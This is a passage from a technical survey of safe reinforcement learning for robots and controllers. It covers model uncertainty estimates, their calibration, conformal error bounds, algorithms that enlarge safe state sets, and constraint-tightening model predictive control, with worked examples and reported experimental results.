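The formula for σ² does not contain y, so for a given kernel, σ depends only on where the agent collected data, not on what it measured there. Its reliability therefore depends on the kernel. If a patch of ice begins at x = 0.3, a process with a length-scale of 1 and data only from the dry side will give a small σ across the ice too. Polymenakos and colleagues fit the length-scale and the other settings to the data, which helps only if the data include some ice. Gaussian processes are also slow with large datasets. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, note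 that the computation needed for prediction grows with the cube of the number of data points, so they use an approximation.

### From uncertainty to an error bound

The multiplier 2 in the table was arbitrary. A safety proof needs a multiplier β for which the bounds really contain the truth. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, call a model well calibrated if

|μ(s, a) − f(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a),

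where f is the true dynamics, and each component of the next state must satisfy its own version of the inequality. The condition has to hold for all states, all actions and all training episodes together, with probability at least 1 − δ.

In this formula, σ is larger where the agent knows less, and β converts it into an actual distance. A smaller δ requires a larger β. In As and colleagues' definition, β also rises from episode to episode, so the bounds tighten only where σ falls faster than β rises.

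The words "for all states" matter because the agent chooses where to go. Suppose each bound individually held with 95% probability. Among 1,000 candidate actions, about 50 bounds would be wrong. An agent searching for high reward within its constraint will tend to pick from those 50, because an action looks better than it is when the model underestimates its danger. Planners exploit model errors this way even without a safety constraint. Over a long run, if bounds failed independently, the chance that 100 of them all held would be 0.6%. When the condition holds everywhere at once, the bounds are valid whichever action the agent picks.

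As and colleagues show that a Gaussian process meets the condition if the true dynamics are as smooth as the kernel implies and their complexity, measured by a certain norm, is at most some number B. Wendl and colleagues rest their safety proof on the same condition and assume that B is known. But B is a property of the function the agent is trying to learn, so in practice someone has to guess it. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues use neural networks instead and mention that engineers can recalibrate such models after training.

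### Ensembles of neural networks

Most large applications measure epistemic uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. Engineers train the networks, often five, from different random starting points and on different resamples of the same data. The networks give similar answers where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same observations, but their answers can diverge where there are no data to constrain them.

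Each network predicts an average next state and a noise variance. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) combines them in the usual way:

total variance = average of the noise variances + variance of the predicted averages.

The first term measures aleatoric uncertainty and the second measures epistemic uncertainty. For the robot on gravel, all five networks might predict a stopping distance of 2 metres with a noise variance of 0.25, so the second term is zero. On wet steel, they might predict 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 metres, each with a noise variance of 0.01. The total is then 0.51, of which 0.50 comes from disagreement among the networks that test stops could remove.

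Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, give a working definition of "well understood". Their *certain area* is the set of state–action pairs whose epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold κ, and they stop any simulated run that leaves it. One of the methods they describe learned to race a small one-wheeled robot after 11 minutes of practice on the real robot, and substantially outperformed a conventional controller.

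*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter inside the model and treats leaving the certain area as a failure, just like a fall or a crash. On a simulated task of moving a cart with an upright pole to a goal far from the initial data, the agent failed at most once in each training run. Disagreement must therefore have been a fairly good guide to the model's accuracy on that task. Eisele and colleagues note that safety in the model transfers to the real system only as far as the model is accurate throughout the certain area, and a value of u below κ does not by itself establish that accuracy.

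### How small errors grow

All the measures so far concern one step. A safety check often has to look 50 or 100 steps ahead, and over that many steps errors compound. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the factor by which the model stretches a difference between two starting states in one step. The error after T steps is then at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

With ε = 1 centimetre and T = 50, the bound is about 10 centimetres if L = 0.9, 50 centimetres if L = 1, and 11.6 metres if L = 1.1. Small errors shrink over time in a stable system and grow in an unstable one, such as a robot balancing on one wheel. The actual error can exceed the bound calculated with a fixed ε, because a drifting prediction may reach states where the model is less accurate and each step adds a larger error.

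Polymenakos and colleagues carry the uncertainty forward with the prediction. At each step they approximate the distribution of possible states by a bell curve and compute how much of it lies in the safe region. They then multiply these probabilities over the run, so fifty steps that are each 99% likely to be safe give a 61% chance for the whole run. Frauenknecht and colleagues found that another common method, which picks one network at random for each step, makes the environment look much more random than it is, because it mixes the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) with the environment's noise. Their alternative separates the two, adds up the information lost to epistemic uncertainty over the steps, and stops the prediction when the sum passes a second threshold, which can happen after one very uncertain step or many slightly uncertain ones.

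How a model is trained also affects its accuracy over many steps. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a model of a four-legged robot and trained one version to predict a single step from real data and another to predict several steps from its own output. On recordings that neither version had seen, the single-step version had 5.9 times as much error over 368 steps as the multi-step version. On one pair of those recordings, the single-step version did worse than a model that always predicts the average state.

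### Good rankings and bad bounds

Singh mainly studied the disagreement measure in a published ensemble of five networks for the same robot. The ensemble's designers use this measure to penalise the reward where the model is unreliable. It ranked predictions by their error very well. Over predictions of 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

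The ensemble's σ greatly underestimated how far its predictions were from the true values. If errors follow a bell curve, bounds of one σ should contain 68% of them, but these bounds contained 16% at one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. To contain 68%, σ would have to be multiplied by 6.6 for one step, 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368 steps, so no single β can correct it at every horizon.

The design was partly at fault. Each of the five networks shared 89% of its parameters with the others, which limited how much their predictions could differ. The published code also fed all five the same averaged prediction at every step, so their differences could not build up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the bounds over 100 steps contained 33% of errors instead of 4.6%. With five completely separate networks, the bounds contained 60%, though this was tested on only four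 stretches of data.

Singh also rescaled σ separately for each prediction length, using nine recordings to choose the factors and a tenth to test them. This corrected the one-σ bounds, but the two-σ bounds contained only 84% of errors over 100 steps, instead of the nominal 95%. Very large errors, which matter most for a safety margin, were more common than in a normal distribution.

These figures come from one robot walking in one way, and Singh did not train a policy, so we don't know how much harm the bad bounds would have done. The ensemble's designers also never claimed that its disagreement was a calibrated interval. But the result shows that two uses of σ have different requirements. A threshold such as κ needs only the ranking, plus some independent test of where to set it, while a margin of βσ also needs the scale, which was wrong here.

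Sometimes ensemble disagreement does not even rank predictions correctly by their error. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied world models that learn from camera images and make predictions in a compressed representation of them. *Biased Dreams*, their paper, covers four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each and an ensemble of five networks. From an unfamiliar starting state, disagreement was high at first, as it should be, but it quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing over the same 50 steps.

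Their explanation is that the predictions drift towards parts of the representation that the training data cover well. All five networks have learned those parts, and their predictions agree there, but the real robot is somewhere else. The model also predicted too much reward, so an agent would tend to be drawn to the mistake. Predictions that restarted from a new image at each step did not have this problem, which suggests that disagreement in such models is informative about the next step but unreliable over a long imagined run. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not fix the problem, because the cause lies in how these models represent the world.

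An ensemble can also be unanimously wrong simply because its networks are all missing the same information. If a car has no temperature sensor and has only driven on dry roads, it can't distinguish ice from any other road, and all five networks will predict the dry stopping distance with hardly any disagreement. The networks disagree where the data leave room for different predictions, so their disagreement does not reveal a flaw they all share.

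### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* avoids relying on a model's own estimate of its uncertainty and sets the bounds from errors the model has actually made. Zhou and colleagues describe the basic procedure:

1. Train a model, and set aside K past observations that it did not train on.
2. For each of them, compute the error, the distance between the predicted and the actual outcome.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position r = (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses.
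4. Use that error as the bound on either side of every new prediction.

With 99 past errors and α = 0.1, r is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the bound is ±0.4 metres. If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The bound works for any kind of model and any shape of noise, but requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely.

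The basic method gives the same width everywhere, so it can't show where an agent could safely have more freedom. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) therefore first scales each error by a learned estimate of how large errors tend to be in that state. The sorted list then supplies a multiplier for that estimate, which plays the same role as β. But the guarantee applies to a randomly drawn new case, not to each kind of case separately. If a tenth of the data comes from icy roads, bounds that always hold on dry roads and always fail on ice could still meet a 90% rate. *Towards Safe World Models* warns of the same problem in rare, safety-critical situations.

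Bounds for a whole run need more data. *Pixels to Proofs* divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of steps, so a 10% allowance over 50 steps leaves 0.2% for each step. With fewer than 499 past errors, position r is beyond the end of the list, so the bound is infinite. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that combining separate bounds for each step can be overly conservative, so it computes one error score for each complete run.

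In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) tested error bounds that vary by state on a simulated car and a simulated quadcopter. The bounds are based on past errors, with more weight given to errors from nearby states. Inside the training region, the bounds met their target of containing 99.33% of one-step errors. The researchers then drove the car through a region missing from its training data, where they had changed how it steered. The errors at first fell outside the bounds, then came back inside as the car added new observations. This recovery was faster when the calibration set held fewer old observations.

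They also compared planners on trips that had to cross unfamiliar ground:

| Planner | Car: failures in 10 runs | Quadcopter: successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No error bounds | 2 | 4 |
| Same bound in every state | 1 | no result |
| Bound that varies by state | 0 | 8 |

The planners ranked as hoped, but with ten runs each, the difference between 0 and 1 failures means little. In familiar environments, all three planners brought the car safely to its goal every time.

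*Adaptive* conformal prediction tries to cope with errors that are not exchangeable by correcting α as it goes. After step k,

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ),

where eₖ is 1 if the last error fell outside its bound and 0 if not, and η is a learning rate. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers αₖ by 0.045 and so widens the next bound, and each hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss. The method, on which some adaptive shields rely to decide when to override an agent, controls the share of misses over a long period. It makes no promise about any particular step, and it widens the bound only after a miss.

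Exchangeability fails when an agent relaxes its own constraints, because looser constraints lead to a different policy, which can change the behaviour the bounds describe. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that plans around a pedestrian who reacts to it. The bounds on the pedestrian's path were supposed to hold in 90% of runs. With a single calibration, that share fell to almost zero. Recalibrating after every episode also gave almost zero in the early episodes, because each calibration described how the pedestrian had reacted to the previous policy. The bounds recovered only once the policy had settled.

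Their own method adds an allowance for how much the next policy change could alter the pedestrian's path, which requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts. It kept the 90% rate throughout. The distance it allowed for error still fell from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the bounds that failed. In a second simulation, with a quadcopter flying among five others, this distance shrank from 8 metres to about 1 while the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. No collisions occurred under any rule, even those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly changed their behaviour when the policy changed.

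## Enlarging the set of allowed states as the model improves

An agent can use a bound on its model's error to decide which states it may enter. It starts in a small set of states that engineers already trust to be safe and gathers data there. It uses those data to work out how bad the neighbouring states could be, and adds the ones that would be acceptable even in the worst case. Then it gathers data in the larger set and repeats the process with the same safety limit.

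A measurement at one state can be used to draw conclusions about neighbouring states only if we assume something that links them. Most methods assume that the safety value changes gradually. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them.

### A corridor of cells

Suppose a robot explores a corridor of numbered cells. Each cell has a safety value, and the robot may enter only cells where that value is at least 0, but it can measure the value only by standing in the cell. Engineers know that the safety value changes by at most 0.5 from one cell to the next.

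The robot starts in cell 0 and measures 1.0. In the worst case, the value falls to 0.5 in cell 1 and to 0 in cell 2, so the robot may enter both. It may not enter cell 3, where the value could be as low as −0.5. The robot drives to cell 2 and measures 0.8, above the worst case. The value in cell 3 must therefore be at least 0.3, so the robot may now enter it. It measures 0.3 there, which matches the worst case. The value in cell 4 could therefore be as low as −0.2, and no other measurement gives a better bound, so the robot stops exploring.

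Cell 4 might have a true value of 0.1, and the next fifty cells might be safe too. The robot will never find out, because it can't certify cell 4 from outside and the only way to the others is through it. More measurements in cell 3 won't help, since 0.3 is the true value there. The robot has no safe tests left, unlike the car in the braking example, which could remove its surplus margin with a few gentle tests.

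How far the robot goes depends heavily on the assumption that the value changes by at most 0.5 per cell. If the engineers had cautiously assumed changes of up to 1.0, and cell 1 had a value of 0.9, the robot would have stopped at cell 1. If they had assumed changes of up to 0.3, it would have gone on into cell 4, where the true value may be −0.2. The drop from 0.8 to 0.3 between cells 2 and 3 shows that a limit of 0.3 is too low, but this protects the robot only if someone has programmed it to check.

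### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It picks from a list of possible decisions, such as electrode settings for stimulating an injured spinal cord, where a bad setting can hurt the patient. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of a reward f, and the true reward must never be below a limit. If we shift the scale so that the limit is 0, a decision x′ joins the safe set when some decision x already in the set satisfies

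ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

Here d is the distance between the two decisions, and ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) is the lower end of a Gaussian process's confidence interval, which replaces the exact measurements in the corridor. If noise made the robot's estimate of the value in cell 0 uncertain by ±0.1, ℓ would be 0.9 there, and the robot would not be allowed into cell 2 until it had measured cell 1.

SafeOpt chooses what to try next from two kinds of safe decision: *expanders*, which would add new decisions to the safe set if their true value were at the top of their confidence interval, and *maximisers*, which could still be the best decision in the safe set. It tries the one with the widest interval.

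The expanders matter because the algorithm often has to try mediocre decisions before it can reach a good one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt, on 100 random test functions, with a simpler rule that always tries the safe decision with the highest possible reward. The simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes skipped decisions at the edge of the safe set, just above the limit, and so got stuck at a local optimum.

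They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe decision and after a finite number of trials finds one within ε of the best it can safely reach. The best decision overall may lie beyond a gap, like the cells at the far end of the corridor, in which case no safe algorithm can be guaranteed to find it. The proof uses the overlap of all the confidence intervals computed so far, so the safe set never shrinks, which is fine as long as all those intervals were correct.

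In tests on recorded film ratings and data from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the safety limit. For one viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, an algorithm without the safety constraint recommended a film below the limit within its first four suggestions. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller, starting from settings already known to be safe.

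### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can follow any decision with any other, but a robot has to travel between states and can get stuck on the way. Turchetta and colleagues dealt with this in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Starting from a safe set S, it may add only the states in

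R(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R_return(S).

R_safe(S) contains the states that pass the Lipschitz test, with an allowance ε for measurement error. R_reach(S) contains the states the robot can reach from S in one action. R_return(S) contains the states from which the robot can get back to S in any number of steps without leaving R_safe(S). If the corridor had a ledge between cells 2 and 3 that the robot could drop down but not climb, cell 3 would be safe and reachable, but SafeMDP would still exclude it from the allowed states.

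Moldovan and Abbeel also required that the agent be able to return, but their method solves a large optimisation problem at every step. SafeMDP treats the safety value and the route separately, so it can plan each trip with an ordinary shortest-path search.

Turchetta and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover in a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover could handle slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety limit at 25, a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. In 525 rounds of measurement, the rover explored more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach. They also tested versions with one part removed. Without the requirement that it be able to return, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it planned a route across the rim of the crater and attempted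 an unsafe move. Without the search for expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The rover's confidence intervals were much narrower than the ones in the proof. With β as the multiplier of σ, the proof requires

β² = 2B + 300 γₜ (log(t/δ))³,

where B bounds the complexity of the safety function and γₜ is the most that t measurements could reveal about it. Even if B and γₜ were both 1, β² at the tenth measurement with δ = 0.1 would be about 29,000. Turchetta and colleagues set it to 2, which makes the intervals about 120 times narrower, and they tuned the kernel to get both safety and good exploration on this terrain. Their stated aim was safety at each round, not over all rounds together. The rover's good behaviour is evidence for the method, then, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

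### Learning the dynamics as well

In SafeMDP, the rover's dynamics were known. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that has to learn its dynamics. The safety constraint is that the system must always be able to return to a chosen resting state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The states from which a given policy brings the system back form that policy's *region of attraction*. Because the region depends on the policy, the agent can enlarge it by improving the policy as well as by learning more about the dynamics.

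They find the region using a *Lyapunov function*, v, which is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from every state with v ≤ c lowers v, a system that starts in that region stays there and eventually reaches the resting state. For mechanical systems, total energy is often a good choice of v.

An agent with an uncertain model can't be sure how far v will fall, so it requires a fall even in the worst case:

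v(μ(x, u)) + L_v β σ(x, u) < v(x) − Lτ.

Here x is the state, u the action under the policy, and μ(x, u) the predicted next state. The constant L_v limits how fast v changes between states. The left-hand side is therefore the highest value v could have after the step. A computer can check the condition only on a grid of states, and the term Lτ, which grows with the grid spacing τ, accounts for the states in between.

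For example, suppose a state has v = 4, a predicted next value of 3, L_v = β = 2, and a grid term of 0.5. If σ is 0.2, the next value could be as high as 3.8, so the state fails because the limit is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Once more data have cut σ to 0.1, the highest possible value is 3.4 and the state passes. The safe set is the largest bowl in which every grid point passes, so one point with high uncertainty can keep the whole set from growing.

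In each round, the agent improves its policy and recomputes the safe region. Among the actions certain to keep it inside that region, it tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain, then updates the model. If exploration brings it close to the edge, it falls back on the current policy. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already shown how to learn a region of attraction for a fixed policy without leaving that region.

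Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to stop it from falling once it tilted past a certain angle. The agent's initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the safe set had grown considerably and still lay inside the true safe set, the policy performed far better than the original, and the pendulum had never fallen. As in the rover experiment, they used 2 instead of the theoretical value of β, so the confidence level applies to each state separately rather than to all states jointly.

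### Safe equilibrium exploration

Berkenkamp and colleagues address how far a safe set can grow if the agent may learn only from inside it. They prove that an idealised version of their algorithm finds the largest region that a given Lyapunov function can certify, but a different function might certify more. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues answered the question without relying on a Lyapunov function and presented a method they call *safe equilibrium exploration*.

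The safe set is the "feasible zone" from the first section: from any state in the set, every next state that is possible under the model is also in the set. The model doesn't assign probabilities to those next states, because a state constraint has to hold even if the least likely outcome occurs.

Suppose a robot is two cells from the edge of a platform, and according to its model, a forward step could move it one, two or three cells. Moving three cells would take it over the edge, so the step is forbidden. If data then rule out three-cell steps, and the robot has a safe action in each of the two cells where it might now end up, the step becomes allowed. Removing a possible outcome can't make a safe action unsafe, so the safe set never shrinks as the model improves.

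The same reasoning shows why the agent needs something like continuity. Suppose it has already found the largest safe set that its model permits. To extend the set at all, it must rule out at least one possible next state of some action outside the set, but it can collect data only inside. It therefore needs an assumption that lets it infer something about actions outside the set from data collected inside. Yang and colleagues conclude that a continuity assumption is necessary, and they choose Lipschitz continuity of the dynamics, but the argument shows only that some assumption linking the inside to the outside is necessary. In the braking example, the assumption was instead that a single unknown braking rate applied at every speed.

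Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues had earlier shown how to build sets of possible outcomes from Lipschitz constants in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose the same action took a robot from position 0 to position 1 and from position 2 to position 3, and the Lipschitz constant L is 1. Position 1 is one unit from each of those starting points, so from there the robot must land within 1 of position 1 and within 1 of position 3, which leaves only position 2. From position 3, which is beyond both starting points, it could land anywhere from 2 to 4. The calculation has no failure probability δ, so the guarantee is absolute if the constant is right.

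Safe equilibrium exploration alternates between the safe set and the model:

1. Find the largest safe set under the current model.
2. Try every action in that set, and replace its possible outcomes with the one that occurred.
3. Outside the set, delete every possible outcome that is incompatible with the data and the Lipschitz constant.
4. Repeat until neither the set nor the model changes.

For step 1, Yang and colleagues compute a number G(x, u) = γᴺ for each state x and action u. N is the number of steps until the agent violates the constraint if every outcome is the worst the model allows and the agent chooses its later actions as well as possible. With γ = 0.9, a violation three steps away gives G = 0.729. If the agent can avoid a violation for ever, G is 0, and the pair belongs to the safe set. G equals 1 in any state that already violates the constraint, and elsewhere

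G(x, u) = γ · max over x′ of [ min over u′ of G(x′, u′) ],

where x′ ranges over the possible next states and u′ over the actions available there. A computer starts from any guess for G and applies this rule repeatedly, and the values converge to the correct ones.

Step 3 is harder because finding every outcome that could be deleted is at least as hard as the NP-complete clique problem, for which no fast general method is known. Yang and colleagues use a simpler test. They delete a possible outcome of one pair if every possible outcome of another pair is further from it than the Lipschitz constant permits. This test can leave in some impossible outcomes, which can make the safe set too small but never too large.

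They call the stopping point an *equilibrium*. There, the safe set is as large as the model allows, and the model is as precise as data from that set allow. They prove that the safe set never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, the process stops after finitely many rounds. The safe set may still be much smaller than the true maximum, as it was for the robot in the corridor, and enlarging it further would require another assumption about the dynamics.

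The method was tested on three simulated tasks. In the double integrator, the agent speeds up or slows down an object on a line. The pendulum must stay within about 29 degrees of its resting position. The unicycle moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle.

| Task | State–action pairs | Rounds until growth stopped | Share of the true largest safe set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 6,355 | 8 | 100% |
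| Pendulum | 3,087 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Unicycle | 35,805 | 10 | 95.78% |

The agent never violated a constraint, but on the pendulum it failed to identify almost half of the true safe set. Yang and colleagues say that the simplified test may have left too many impossible outcomes in the model, or that no safe data could have revealed the missing states, but they don't decide between the two explanations.

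The agent had a lot of help at the start. On the double integrator, the designers built the initial model by drawing a small ball around the *true* next state for each action, and they made the model exact near the resting state. Without that exact region, the agent found 0.04% of the safe set instead of 100%. A real agent would have to get its first model from physics or old data. The experiments also measured only the size of the set, not the reward a policy could earn in it. A larger set leaves room for better policies, but we can't tell from these results how much better.

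The method is also very sensitive to the Lipschitz constant. For the double integrator the true constant is 1.73.

| Constant given to the agent | Rounds | Share of the true largest safe set found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 16% was enough to stop exploration almost at once. A larger constant rules out fewer outcomes, so the safe set grows less in the first round. The agent then has less data for the second round, and the set stops growing. On the pendulum, raising the constant from 3 to 4 cut the share from 52% to under 9%.

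Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it until the agent finds a reasonable safe set, without going below the true value. But the set may keep growing even after the constant falls below that value. They also suggest estimating the constant statistically from the steepest changes in existing data. Like the length-scale of a Gaussian process, this estimate can miss the edge of a patch of ice if the data come only from dry roads. They add that an error in the model need not cause an accident if the worst outcome the model predicts is at least as bad as what really happens.

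### When actions have random outcomes

All the agents so far got the same result whenever they repeated an action in the same state, but a rover on sand does not always. If the robot in the corridor sometimes slid one cell too far, it could not step forward from cell 2 even after certifying cell 3, because it might end up in cell 4.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP's approach to such cases. The robot may aim for a new state only if every state where it could land is safe and has a way back. A way back now means that the robot can return to the earlier safe set with probability 1, however many times it slips, with no chance of entering an uncertified state along the way. The robot learns the safety values with a Gaussian process but must know the probabilities of slipping in advance.

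They ran 80 trials on eight simulated maps with hazards. The robot moved as intended 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally to one side or the other. It reached its goal in every trial and never violated the limit. An earlier algorithm that ignores randomness, which they modified to re-plan after a slip, succeeded in 35% of trials and violated the limit in the other 65%.

The guarantee is weaker when positions vary continuously. Shinde and colleagues assume that the slips follow a bell curve, and they drop the requirement of a way back. The robot then checks only that the places where it may land are safe with high confidence. Each method made 425 runs on the same eight maps:

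| Method | Reached the goal | Violated the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier algorithm | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.35% | 6.82% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, with β lowered when stuck | 88.47% | 9.88% |

They attribute most of the remaining violations to poor Gaussian process settings. In the last version, the algorithm cuts β by 1% each time the robot runs out of places to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45. The robot can explore further this way only by accepting a greater risk that its bounds are wrong, which in effect loosens the limit.

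They also had a simulated arm push its way past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any too far. They treated uncertainty about each bottle as random slipping. With a moderate level of assumed randomness, the arm succeeded in 82% of 55 trials and tipped a bottle too far in 4%. With a slightly higher level, it succeeded in 76% and never tipped one too far. The earlier algorithm, using the same object representation, succeeded in 36% and failed the safety test in 51%. On a real table, the arm got past weighted crisp tubes in two demonstrations and kept them all within the safety limit, while a simple controller that headed straight for the goal knocked them over.

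### Why the problems stay small

The largest problem Yang and colleagues attempted was a unicycle with three state variables, which is very small by the standards of robotics. Their test for impossible outcomes repeatedly compares every state–action pair with every other. With N pairs and at most M possible next states for each, the work grows in proportion to N³M³. Halving the grid spacing for the unicycle would give 16 times as many pairs and about 8 times as many possible next states, so the bound on the work would rise about two-million-fold.

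The Lyapunov method needs only one pass over its grid to check a policy, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With ten values per variable, the grid has 100 trillion states. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a fine grid only where necessary. They also point out that the check doesn't have to run in real time, because the agent can keep using the last certified policy during the computation.

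Yang and colleagues propose replacing their tables with two neural networks, one to estimate G and another to judge whether a given next state is possible. They have not tested this, and a network can wrongly delete an outcome that the exact procedure would have kept. Shinde and colleagues avoid a full grid by checking states only as the robot's planner reaches them, but their method no longer guarantees that the robot can get back. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, keeps a set of safe policies instead of safe states. A predictive controller avoids listing states by checking only the next few steps of its current plan, with a margin for the model's error.

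## Shrinking safety margins where predictions are accurate

An agent that plans only its next few moves needs to know how far off its forecast could be along its planned route, rather than have a complete list of safe states. It can then keep a wide safety margin where the forecast is poor and a narrow one where it is good.

Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle. The distance it needs to stop is

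speed² / (2 × friction × 9.81),

where friction is a coefficient that depends on the tyres and the road. At first the agent knows only that friction lies somewhere between 0.3, as on snow, and 0.9, as on dry asphalt, so it must allow 17.0 metres. After many trips along one stretch of road, its data narrow the range there to 0.55–0.65, and it can allow 9.3 metres. The true friction is 0.6, for which 8.5 metres would be enough. On ground it has never visited, it still has to allow 17.0 metres.

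The margin on the familiar stretch has fallen from 8.5 metres to 0.8, which leaves little room for error in the range. If a leaking pipe had left one patch with a friction of 0.4, the car would need 12.7 metres to stop there. It would have allowed only 9.3, so it would hit the obstacle at about 5 metres per second.

### Constraint tightening

Engineers often vary margins in this way with *model predictive control*. The controller uses a model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead over the next few steps and searches for the best sequence that satisfies the constraints. It carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again.

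The predictions will be slightly wrong, so the controller surrounds each predicted state with an error region that should contain the real one. It accepts a plan only if every region lies entirely inside the safety limit. Engineers call this *constraint tightening*. If a position x must not exceed x_max, the condition at step i of the plan is

μᵢ ≤ x_max − βσᵢ,

where μᵢ is the predicted position, σᵢ its uncertainty, and β the multiplier that turns uncertainty into an error bound. The margin is βσᵢ, so it differs from state to state and from step to step. For example, if a model car must stay within 20 centimetres of the centre of a track and β is 2, the planned path may run 18 centimetres from the centre where σ is 1 centimetre, but only 10 where σ is 5.

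Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, derive β from the required probability of satisfying each constraint. If errors follow a bell curve, β = 2 gives a 2.28% chance of crossing a given limit at a given step. Their σᵢ includes random disturbances as well as epistemic uncertainty, so more data can shrink the margin but not eliminate it.

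### Planning with Gaussian processes

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, combined constraint tightening with a Gaussian process and proved that the result was safe. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, starts from a rough physical model and learns that model's error from data. Its error regions are ellipsoids. To get from one region to the next, it moves the whole ellipsoid as the model predicts, then enlarges it to allow for an error of

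βσ + ½L₁r² + L₂r

in each component of the state. Here r is the distance from the ellipsoid's centre to its furthest point, L₁ limits how sharply the physical model curves, and L₂ limits how fast the model's error changes between states. The first term covers what the agent has not learned. The other two are necessary because the algorithm makes its prediction at the centre of the ellipsoid, and the prediction is less accurate for states near the edge.

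These regions can soon become too large to be useful, especially if the plan is a fixed list of actions, which ignores the corrections the controller will make on the way. Suppose each step adds 2 centimetres of error and existing errors grow by 20% per step. After five steps, the region extends about 15 centimetres either side of the prediction. If steering corrections instead cut existing errors by 40% per step, it extends less than 5 centimetres. Koller and colleagues therefore include such corrections in the plan.

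They also require every plan to end in a small set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the planner finds no acceptable new plan at the next step, the agent follows the rest of the old one and then switches to that controller. The agent can therefore leave the set without proof that the states outside it are safe indefinitely, as long as it has a way back. If the Gaussian process meets the smoothness condition described earlier, the probability that the agent never violates a constraint is at least 1 − δ.

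They tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor, starting from 25 measurements and using plans of one to five steps. With one-step plans, the agent could explore only just outside the small set. Four-step plans gathered the most information. Five-step plans did slightly worse because the error region at the end of the plan was often too large to fit inside the set. Longer plans generally did badly at first but overtook shorter ones as the model improved. This is direct evidence that smaller error regions let an agent go further. As in earlier experiments, they fixed β at 2 instead of using the larger value from the proof.

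### Lap times before and after learning

Hewing and colleagues gave up strict guarantees for speed by approximating the possible states at each step with a bell curve. In one simulation, an underwater vehicle had to pitch upwards without its angle falling more than 10 degrees below the target. Their controller had no data on how water resistance would affect this manoeuvre, so its first plan kept a margin from the limit. An ordinary controller that ignored the uncertainty violated the limit on both upward changes of angle.

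They then raced a remote-controlled car, which had 20 milliseconds to compute each plan. It first drove 20 laps with a badly tuned physical model. They trained a Gaussian process on 325 measurements from those laps, and the car drove 20 more.

| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Best lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average error of one-step predictions | 0.73 | 0.33 |
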